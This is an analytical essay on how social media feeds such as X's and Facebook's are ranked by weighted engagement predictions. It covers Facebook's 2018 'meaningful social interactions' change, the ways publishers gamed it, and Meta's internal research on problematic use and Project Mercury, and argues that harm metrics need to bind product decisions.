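# Why social media recommender systems resist limits on their design, and what harm metrics would need to bind product decisions

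## How a social media feed is ranked, and how companies decide to change it

A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or accounts each platform user sees, and in what order. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) traces the technique to the collaborative filtering of the 1990s, which recommended an item to one person because similar people had liked it. Recommender systems now order the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that they do this mostly by predicted engagement. Engagement means anything users do that the platform counts, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and time spent.

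Large platforms also have long lists of rules against threats, spam and many other kinds of posts, and staff and software remove or hide posts that break them. Limits on the design of the product, such as how it ranks posts or when it sends notifications, are much rarer. Lubin and Gilbert (2023) observe in *Accountability Infrastructure* that any restraints on the platforms' pursuit of growth have mostly been rules about content.

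The R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, which is critical of many such laws, describes a decade-long surge in lawmakers' attempts to regulate how platforms sort and deliver posts. Companies can also change their designs when they have to. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) points out that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to a set of new features and settings for teenagers under pressure from the attorneys general of almost all US states. Yet there are still many rules about posts and few about design, in good part because of how a feed works and how companies decide to change it.

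### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X offers the most detailed current example. According to Social Media Today, the company published part of its ranking code in 2023 but did not keep it up to date. On 13 August 2026 it released the code it runs in production, including the numbers used to order posts. Antipov's report for the Russian site SecurityLab, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026), lists those numbers. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the code, traces a single request through the system, and its main figures match Antipov's. Other platforms differ in the details, but the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that their similarities far outweigh their differences.

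When a user opens the feed, the system first narrows millions of posts to a manageable pool of candidates. This step is quick and rough because no platform could score every post for every user in the fraction of a second available. X describes two main sources of candidates in the notes to its code: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts that a machine-learning model picks from all other accounts because they seem likely to interest the user. JOPR puts the combined pool at a few thousand posts.

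A second model then predicts what this user would do with each candidate. X's model makes about sixty separate predictions per post. Most are probabilities that the user will take a particular action, such as liking the post, replying, reposting it, copying its link, muting the author or reporting it. Narayanan summarises the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts. The predictions draw on extensive records of past behaviour. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos. Even so, the predictions are weak for any one person and post. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, across the millions of people whose feeds they shape.

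The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and sorts the posts by the total:

score(user, post) = Σ over actions of [ weight(action) × P(action | user, post) ]

This weighted sum is the ranking objective. The model learns the probabilities from data, and people at the company choose the weights. On X, a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and a copied link 20. Negative reactions lower a post's score, with weights of −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting and −234 for a report.

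After the release, many people wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), and X's developers added a note the next day to correct this. The report weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it already has. Antipov explains that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so without a large weight it would hardly affect the score.

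After computing the sum, X adjusts the scores. When an author has several posts in the list, X cuts the second to 62.5% of its score and later ones further, eventually to 25%. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, and reshuffles the top of the list for variety. Finally, separate visibility rules remove posts with labels such as spam. The ranking keeps 50 posts, and the user gets 35 of them.

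Narayanan gives a practical reason for ranking posts by engagement. A company may care about revenue, user satisfaction and perhaps civic goals, but none of these helps software decide which post to put third on one person's screen at a given moment. Engagement does, because the system can record within seconds whether the user reacted to each post. Engineers know that engagement is a proxy for the company's goals.

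### What one weight can do

Suppose two posts are competing for the top of one user's feed. The first is a friend's holiday photograph, which the user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. The second is a stranger's political jibe, which the user has a 4% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The like weight stays at X's value of 0.5, and only the reply weight changes.

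| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Political jibe | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 | 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06 |

The jibe ranks first with X's actual weight for replies, but the photograph ranks first if that weight is 1. The order flips at a reply weight of about 2.7. The posts and the user's tastes are the same in both cases, and neither post breaks any rule.

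Suppose the user also has a one in two thousand chance of reporting the jibe. The negative weight on reports takes 0.117 off the jibe's score, leaving 0.103, and the photograph ranks first again. But if the chance of a reply then rises from 4% to 6%, the jibe's score climbs to 0.203 and it returns to the top. A high enough chance of a reply can therefore offset the penalty for an unwelcome reaction.

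Companies change these weights often. Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that Twitter had already revised its weights once in the short time since the 2023 release. Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions" was essentially a new set of weights in a similar formula. Outsiders cannot work out real scores even if they have the weights, because the probabilities come from a model trained on behaviour data that only the company holds. For much the same reason, the experts cited in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* thought a release of X's code was not very informative.

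### Feedback between the feed and the people who use it

In practice, the feed helps produce the probabilities that the two-post example treats as given. It is part of several feedback loops, cycles in which a system's output changes behaviour that then becomes the system's input.

One feedback loop runs between the user and the model. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes it as running from behaviour to data, to the algorithm, to exposure, and back to behaviour, with small initial differences growing over time. If someone replies angrily to a few posts, the model's estimate that they will reply to similar ones rises. The feed then shows them more of these posts, which gives them more chances to reply.

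There is some evidence of this on X from a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In September and October 2024, the study recruited 715 American users, who answered a questionnaire about their values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. Posts from accounts they followed tended to match their values, while those the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of users' interactions but appeared to have a disproportionate influence on what they saw next. Because the study was observational, it cannot cleanly separate the effect of the ranking from the supply of posts on X or people's own habits. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, but Ziv Epstein, a co-author, declined to say why.

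X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed the mechanism in a reply to the study, writing that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts that draw reactions by provoking anger, and that the company had since dealt with it. This seems to be the change that Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) covered in July, when Bier complained that replies had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier described a "15x boost" to the reply predictor for friends' posts, but the published settings add 15 to the usual weight of 5, so replies to original posts between people who follow each other now carry a weight of 20, four times the ordinary figure. By Bier's account the change cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't check that, but if it is even roughly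 right, the weight on predicted replies had done a great deal of harm, and X undid much of it by adding the boost for friends' posts, without any new rule about what people may post.

Another loop connects the ranking with the people who make posts, who watch what spreads and produce more of it. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, which led to a flood of misleading and sexualised thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal, which is probably one reason very short videos remained popular there after it lifted its length limit. Creators have a strong incentive to adapt because reach is so unequal. Narayanan reports that an account's most viewed video on TikTok is on average 64 times as popular as its median one. A post that is 10% more engaging than another can end up with a hundred times its reach as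 the difference compounds. He also cites research finding that American politicians became less civil online because incivility drew attention.

This second loop makes design harder to judge from outside, because a ranking change alters which existing posts people see and, weeks or months later, what people post.

### Tests, targets and vetoes

In a third loop, the company uses the results of its tests to make its next product decision. Its basic tool is the A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get a changed product and others do not. For example, an engineer who wants to raise the weight on replies releases the new version to a random 1% of users and compares them with a control group over the following days or weeks, checking whether they open the app more often or stay longer. If the numbers improve, the company releases the change to everybody, the changed product becomes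 the baseline for the next test, and the engineer looks for another similar change. For some decisions, software called a contextual bandit runs the comparison and adjusts the product with little human involvement.

A team's targets determine what counts as an improvement. Many technology companies use "objectives and key results", in which a team sets a goal for the quarter and a few figures that would show it had been met. Lubin and Gilbert say that product teams prioritise figures oriented to growth. A team that must raise daily users by 1% has good reason to test a new notification, but no particular reason to find out how it affects users' sleep. The team can therefore cause harm without intending to. Decisions are also spread over many teams, and Lubin and Gilbert argue that this alone makes the effects of important decisions hard to see.

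Short tests also miss slow effects. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year, which it learned only because it ran the test that long. Narayanan says platforms run tests that long for a few especially important decisions, since waiting months for every result would halt development. They make countless other changes in the meantime, so if users leave after six months, platforms have no good way to tell which change was responsible.

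Companies can measure the combined effect of many small changes by comparing most users with a holdout group, which stays on an older version of the product for a long time while everyone else receives each new release. Suppose a company ships forty releases in a year, and each reduces the average user's sleep by twenty seconds a night. None of the forty tests would be likely to detect so small a loss, but by the end of the year the holdout group would be sleeping about thirteen minutes a night longer than everyone else. The comparison would not show which releases to undo. X's published code contains something called a holdout, but according to JOPR it withholds particular posts from particular viewers rather than keeping users on an old version, and its default setting is zero.

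Even a very long holdout can miss harms that spread beyond the users who get a ranking change, because an A/B test assumes that what happens to one group does not affect the other. If the change coarsens public debate, it does so for the control group too, and for people who have never installed the app, so the two groups may look much the same however large the damage is. Creators cause a similar problem because they adapt to the feed that most users have, and the holdout group sees their posts too.

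Besides growth targets, companies commonly use "guardrail" measures, which a change must not worsen by more than a set amount, however much it helps the team's target. Typical guardrails are crash rates, loading times and revenue. Narayanan reports that platforms will not accept a slower experience for users, and that they rank posts in two stages to avoid one. Engineers already accept it as routine that companies block product changes because of measures like these.

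Whether a proposed change is released depends on which metrics can block it. Facebook once surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained models to recognise the difference, and found that posts with higher reach were more likely to be bad. It then built a model to push such posts down the feed. The first version reduced the amount of objectionable material people saw, but they also opened the app less often, so Facebook released a weaker version instead. The frequency of app opens was in effect a guardrail, and it limited a change meant to reduce harm. The case comes from leaked documents and covers one decision, so it cannot establish how often such trade-offs go the same way. It does show that a company can measure a harm, find a remedy that works and still weaken it, because the harm metric could not block that decision.

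### Rules about posts and limits on design

The rules that platforms enforce are mostly suited to acute harm, which Lubin and Gilbert define as damage that a discrete act by one person or system does to another person in a short time. Clear examples are making a threat and publishing somebody's home address. Structural harm builds up over time through exposure to a series of damaging objects or systems, and its effects appear in a defined population. If thirteen-year-olds who use an app sleep worse year after year, that may be a structural harm even if none of the videos they watched were objectionable.

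Content moderation, the review and possible removal of individual posts under written rules, is fairly well suited to acute harm. Moderators get many cases wrong, but they can judge a specific post against a rule and remove it if it breaks the rule. Structural harm has no single offending post to remove. A moderator who reviewed a thousand dieting videos one at a time might rightly approve them all, and the harm, if any, would come from one girl receiving all of them. To prevent that, a company would need a design restraint, meaning a limit on how the product ranks posts, presents them or prompts users. For example, it might cap the weight on predicted watch time or stop notifications at night.

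The boundary between content moderation and design restraints is not perfectly sharp, because platforms often use the ranking system to demote a post they dislike instead of deleting it. Demotion still belongs with content moderation because it begins with a judgement about the post, whereas a design restraint applies whatever the post says.

Lowering the weight on replies also affects every user's feed and probably several teams' targets, whereas removing a threatening post affects only a handful of people. Lubin and Gilbert argue that any substantial design change has an immediate, visible effect on the number of users, which companies have little reason to accept. This is harder to dispute than their claim that platforms maximise engagement at all costs, which seems too strong given that X gives up some predicted engagement for variety and Facebook did release its weaker model.

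Stray and colleagues point out that a ban on false news gives no guidance on which true stories a news feed should select, and that if social media should not optimise for engagement, it has to optimise for something else. People disagree deeply about what that should be. This disagreement is a serious problem for anyone who wants to redesign the feed from first principles, but it is less serious for a narrower limit that keeps the company's objective and forbids only changes that make a specified harm worse by more than an agreed amount.

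Such a restraint depends on a metric that binds the decision. A metric binds when a bad enough result stops a release or forces the company to reverse it, regardless of how the change affects engagement. If the company only reports the metric afterwards, the change stays in place, even if the figure is accurate and public. An accountability metric is a measure of harm that is calculated alongside engagement and binds decisions in this way. Lubin and Gilbert's 2023 proposal would place such measures next to the growth targets that product teams already have.

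## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed the ranking objective of its News Feed, the main feed in its app. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The change appeared to be a design restraint because it applied to every post, regardless of subject, and the company accepted in advance that it would lose some engagement. Within about a year, Facebook's own staff were reporting that the change had increased anger on the platform. When they proposed ways to undo the damage, the company treated the new metric as a reason to refuse.

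Most of the evidence comes from Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's civic integrity team, who shared more than 1,300 internal documents. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list the documents that the technology site Gizmodo has published, which include research reports, proposals and employee conversations. A former integrity worker warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that Facebook's internal "posting culture" makes the leaks easy to misread. A memo is good evidence of what its writer found or feared, but weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed.

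### A change with two motives

In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Facebook's head of News Feed, Adam Mosseri, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those higher. It would also favour posts from friends and family over public content. Mosseri warned publishers and businesses that they might lose reach, particularly if their posts drew few comments. He said Facebook would continue to demote "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. The company had therefore foreseen one way of gaming the new ranking and had a rule against such posts.

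Zuckerberg gave well-being as the reason, citing research suggesting that passively consuming media, notably video, was worse for people than interacting with each other. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the leaked documents, identified another motive that the company publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people had been writing fewer personal posts for years, and staff feared that users would eventually leave. The company put its plan together quickly that December, according to Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*.

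The two motives did not have to conflict. In an internal training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But Facebook could count comments every day, and it had no equally ready measure of whether people felt closer to their friends.

### Thirty points for a comment

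Facebook called its new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. It gave points for each thing a user did with a post, and a like counted as one point. The table shows the values that Hagey and Horwitz report for 2018. The later changes come from Merrill and Oremus's 2021 Washington Post report, *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, and from Arvind Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

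| What a user did | Points in 2018 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | The unit for everything else |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5, cut to 4 during the year | 1.5 in 2020; from September 2020, 0 for "angry" and 2 for "love" and "sad" |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 1.5 in 2020 |
| Reshare with text | 30 | 1.5 in 2020 |
| Significant comment | 30 | Still high in 2020 |

Narayanan gives a single 2018 weight of 30 for reshares. This is presumably the weight for reshares with added text, since reshares without text had a weight of 5.

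Facebook used MSI points in ranking as the weights on predicted actions, much as in X's formula, and then adjusted the total for how close the user was to the person who had posted. The company also used the points that users actually generated to evaluate the feed as a whole.

Narayanan sees the adjustment for closeness as a deliberate attempt to resist pure engagement. A model trained on behaviour would already have learned to show friends' posts to people who engage with them, so Facebook probably added the preference by hand to favour friends even when that reduced engagement in the short term. The adjustment was a real restraint, but the points for comments and reshares worked against it, because a stranger's post that started a big enough argument could still outscore a friend's news.

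That autumn, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about a BuzzFeed hit, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who attacked BuzzFeed for writing it or argued with each other about race. If all 16,000 comments counted as significant, they were worth as much as 480,000 likes, before any adjustment for closeness. Peretti complained that BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching a wide audience, and that staff felt pressure to make bad content.

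The early results nevertheless gave Facebook reasons to carry on. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, although Hagey and Horwitz do not say by how much. Tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the drop in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, and many felt that the quality of their feeds had gone down.

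### How publishers and parties adapted

Falling traffic gave publishers a pressing reason to adapt. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart compared with the previous six months. Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, which drew comments and reactions and so moved their posts higher in the feed.

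The most specific accounts come from an internal report of April 2019, in which two researchers described what European parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed this to the algorithm change. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks on opponents, but that these got the most engagement and "you use what works". Some parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. Polish parties spoke of a "social civil war" online, according to a Washington Post report that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted.

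This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, which is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Before the change, a long comment thread was a fair sign that people had something to say to one another. Once a comment could count as much as thirty likes, the ranking system favoured posts with many comments, whatever had prompted them, and people who wanted a larger audience wrote more posts of that kind. Both effects weakened the link between comments and good conversation, and the second grew as more people learned what worked.

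People pushed posts up the feed with comments consisting only of "yes" or a single full stop, each of which counted for fifteen likes until 2020. Users could also promote content unintentionally. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the "angry" reaction to show that they disliked something, but doing so made Facebook show similar posts more often.

It is less certain how far the change itself made politics nastier. Parties have reasons to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and BuzzFeed had reason to criticize the change because it had lost traffic. But the Polish team's admission about its own posts was unflattering, and its account fits what Facebook's data scientists saw independently. Outside evidence is mixed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party groups, which found that engagement with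 Republican pages rose markedly on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. Kevin Reuning, one of the researchers, said they could not determine the cause without the actual algorithm. Republican leaders had met Facebook executives that June to complain that the company's changes were hurting them.

Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined about six million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries, including Poland and Spain. Negative posts were less common than others and drew less engagement. These results are evidence against the common belief that negative content always does better on Facebook. They can't show what happened in 2018 and 2019, because the data cover news organisations rather than political parties and start in January 2020, the year Facebook cut the weights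 on reshares and reactions.

### The fixes, and the condition on them

Staff focused on reshares because they had found that false, toxic and violent posts were unusually common among them. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original poster.

Others later focused on "downstream MSI", Facebook's name for the part of the ranking that credited a post for the interactions it was likely to prompt as people passed it on. If the system predicted that a user would reshare a post and that her friends and their friends would then comment on it, those expected comments raised the post's score in her own feed. The formula therefore gave extra weight to posts that were likely to spread widely. Early tests showed that reducing this credit for civic and health posts helped limit the spread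 of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

Limiting the fix to those subjects meant that software first had to recognise which posts were civic. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal note, explains that this software missed many posts in the countries where Facebook thought violence most likely. The team proposed a month-long test of three measures there that applied whatever a post said:

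- a speed limit on posts moving quickly down a chain of reshares
- a demotion for posts two or more reshares away from the original
- the removal of the downstream credit from all posts

The team planned to test each measure on about 1% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, with another 1% as a control group. It thought these design restraints were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts, because they changed how things went viral. According to a comment under the note, Facebook had already demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found that this reduced inflammatory content. But the team was developing the measures for crises, and planned to judge them partly by their effect on "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (a session is a visit to the app).

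In April 2020, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented several proposals to Zuckerberg, including a wider removal of the downstream credit. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. By her account, a material loss of MSI was enough to block a launch, though she did not define "material". Nearly a year and a half later, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

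The history of the "angry" reaction shows that the expected loss did not always occur. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the value of the reaction that July and again later in the year, but were turned down both times. According to Merrill and Oremus, one employee attributed a refusal to caution about treating emotions differently from one another. Some staff pointed out that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protests against corrupt regimes. These are serious objections, and Narayanan thinks Facebook's engineers left themselves so little control in large part because they wanted to stay neutral between kinds of content.

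When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity was unaffected. Activity may have held steady because the reaction was rare, with 429 million clicks a week compared with 63 billion likes. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the Post's account and retold the story as one of engineers who had to choose some weight for a new kind of signal. That is a fair description of 2017, but it is less convincing for late 2019, when the company had its own research results and kept the weight anyway.

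Content moderation could not make up for a badly chosen objective. Facebook usually penalized a post it considered bad by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed. Live video caused a related problem. Facebook gave it a weight of up to 600 to encourage people to use it, and capped the weight at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021.

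Even the fixes Facebook adopted may have had side effects. Narayanan notes that the company cut the weight on reshares in 2020 but left the weight on comments high, so posts written to provoke comments may have done even better. He says nobody outside the company can know without later documents.

Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had an integrity team to find and limit such problems. He also said that Facebook had reduced its reliance on engagement for political posts because the disadvantages had come to outweigh the benefits. Stone is right that one formula did not create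 political hostility. But Backstrom's defence relies on the integrity team, whose wider proposals had to meet the condition on MSI.

### TikTok and the move away from friends

The aim of showing people more from their friends did not last. The best figures are in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the November 2025 ruling in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected a claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. By January 2025, Americans spent 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. In two years, the share had dropped by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Most of the remaining time went to short videos from strangers, chosen by software, which was close to the passive viewing Zuckerberg had said in 2018 he wanted to reduce.

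TikTok had a lot to do with it. The app launched in the United States in 2018, and as it became popular, young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter. By 2021 Meta estimated that people who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17–26% less because of it. Meta copied the format as Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. In a test that withheld Reels from a control group, Instagram users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app. Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had ever changed time spent by nearly as much. Reels carried fewer advertisements, so Meta accepted lower advertising revenue in the short term to make the switch.

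Competition was one cause, but the court found that people had also become less willing to post publicly and were sending things to friends in private messages instead, so Meta was running out of friends' posts to show. Facebook also tested showing some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, and time spent hardly changed in either group. The court took this as evidence that users do not really want more friends' content, whatever they say in surveys. But the result is equally consistent with users enjoying such a feed more without spending any longer on it.

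Competition gives a single company a substantial reason not to restrain its feed. Meta's expert witness, the economist John List, paid people $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds and turned disproportionately to Meta's other app, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. If Facebook alone made its feed less compelling, it would probably lose some of its users' time to other feeds built on similar principles, and the people who moved might be no better off. A limit that applied to every large platform at once would largely avoid this problem.

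Competition explains only part of Facebook's behaviour, though. The company was already worried about falling engagement in 2017, before TikTok had launched in the United States. Fear of TikTok is also a poor reason for Facebook to have kept awarding points for angry reactions, which turned out to add nothing to users' activity.

### When the restraint is made of engagement

The 2018 change limited time spent watching by rewarding other kinds of engagement, above all comments and reshares. Facebook accepted the drop in watching time. But a score built from user actions cannot distinguish a conversation from a quarrel, because both consist of comments, so the harm that staff were reporting counted as success.

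Facebook then made matters worse by making fixes conditional on the same score, because this rule was most likely to block the fixes that worked best. If a thousand people each liked a friend's photograph instead of writing a long, angry comment, their interactions would earn 1,000 points instead of 30,000. A fix that prevented a few quarrels might have passed because the loss of points seemed immaterial, but one that prevented a great many would have shown a very large loss.

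The rule had a sound form, since a bad enough result on an agreed metric could stop a launch. To protect users, Facebook would have had to apply it to a metric that gets worse when they are harmed, such as the survey answers about feed quality that it was already collecting in the summer of 2018. Publishers and political parties would also have found survey answers harder to manipulate, because provoking more comments would not raise a random sample of users' opinions of their feeds.

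## Meta's own studies of teenagers and of people who left its apps

Meta had little difficulty measuring how people felt about its products. Between 2018 and 2023, its researchers asked well over 100,000 Facebook and Instagram users about their well-being, bad experiences and control over their use of the apps. They also designed an experiment on people who stopped using the apps. The public learned most of the results from leaks and lawsuits.

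Many of these documents come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that American school districts filed in their case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The districts wanted to persuade a judge to let the case go to trial, and they chose which lines of Meta's documents to quote. Others come from *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), in which a judge of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court found that the design of Meta's apps harms teenagers but ordered no change to its algorithms. Scientists still disagree about how much social media affects adolescents' mental health. The documents are better evidence of what Meta could measure and what it did with the results than of the size of that effect.

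### Counting people who struggled to stop

Meta's researchers mostly wrote of "problematic use". When one of them asked whether to call it addiction, the reply was "we would never want to say that!" They counted a person's use as problematic if the person reported lacking control over their Facebook use or feeling guilty about it, and also reported damage to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. Both had to occur "very often" or "all the time".

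| Year | Whom the study covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 American Facebook users | 3.1% had severe problems and 55% mild ones |
| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2022 | Teenagers who used Instagram in a given week | 18.3% showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and 7.4% showed late-night use |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries | On Instagram, nearly 40% reported using it without paying attention, and 20% had trouble controlling their use |

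Meta had revised its questions and included more countries, so the rise from 3.1% to 12.5% does not mean that the problem quadrupled in a year. The 2022 figures, which the New Mexico judge took from an internal presentation called "Late Night Use", describe behaviour. Meta's researchers associated problematic use with checking the app often, spending a long time in it and scrolling passively late at night. A teenager can do all of these things without distress, so 18.3% is not a rate of addiction. The 7.4% is easier to interpret because it covers use at hours when most people would otherwise be asleep.

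According to the districts, Meta published the 3.1% figure but never the results from 2019 or 2023. The published paper, *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), called 3.1% an upper bound. The districts say this was false because it left out the 55% with mild problems. Whether it was false depends on whether mild problems should count, which researchers could reasonably dispute. Leaving 3.1% as the only public figure is harder to defend after a larger study with revised questions produced one four times as high.

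The research also identified notifications as something Meta could change. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* found that people with problematic use received 27.4% more notifications than others. This could be because heavy users have more activity on their accounts. But another internal study found that two-thirds of teenagers with problematic late-night use had started a session from a notification, so notifications at night are an obvious thing to test.

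Meta also knew that sending fewer notifications might reduce the time teenagers spent on its apps. A May 2020 presentation about teenagers, which the New Mexico judge quoted, had a diagram with arrows from "Fewer Notifications" to "Fewer Sessions" to "Less Time Spent". In December 2020 a senior data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience warned colleagues that the drive for more sessions encouraged Meta to make its products more addictive "without providing much more value".

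### Project Mercury

Surveys like these cannot show whether Facebook makes people unhappy or whether unhappy people use Facebook more. In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that could help distinguish between these explanations. They planned to pick users at random and ask some of them to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, while the others carried on as normal. The audience-measurement firm Nielsen would help run the experiment. The team would compare the two groups' well-being, news consumption, political polarization and daily social contact, using surveys, Meta's own logs and data from participants' phones. The researchers thought their design was "of much higher quality" than the outside research.

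In the team's pilot, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a document from September 2020. Meta then halted the project, saying internally that participants' answers reflected "the existing media narrative around the company".

Some employees disagreed. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes another employee who insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A third worried that Meta would look like the tobacco companies if it kept bad results to itself and they leaked.

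The districts say Meta did exactly this. According to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*, Meta says that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that it has long done research and taken steps to protect teenagers.

Meta's objection has some merit, because participants know they have given up Facebook, and those who have read for years that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. The pilot also lasted only a week, and the districts' account of it gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effects. But researchers run pilots largely to find problems like this before the main study. They could have asked participants beforehand what they thought of Facebook, then checked whether only its critics felt better after leaving. Although the flaw is a good reason to distrust the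 pilot's result, it doesn't justify ending the project instead of improving it.

The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 the Senate asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and Facebook answered "No" to both. The pilot does not directly contradict those answers, because it tested the effect of leaving Facebook and the Senate asked about teenage girls who used it more. The districts have better evidence in a 2019 internal report that young people openly blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression, though this too was young people's own explanation rather than a measured correlation. Facebook's answers were still unhelpful, since Meta had the logs and survey staff to look for such a correlation. In a related case brought by the states, the US District Court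 for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* leaves the deception claims undecided because neither side had identified the particular statements at issue.

### Larger experiments that Meta could not block

Economists had already run an experiment much like the one Meta was planning. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) reports that 580 people left and 1,081 did not. Those who left spent more time with family and friends and watching television, and they still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations (SD), where one SD is the usual spread of a measure across people.

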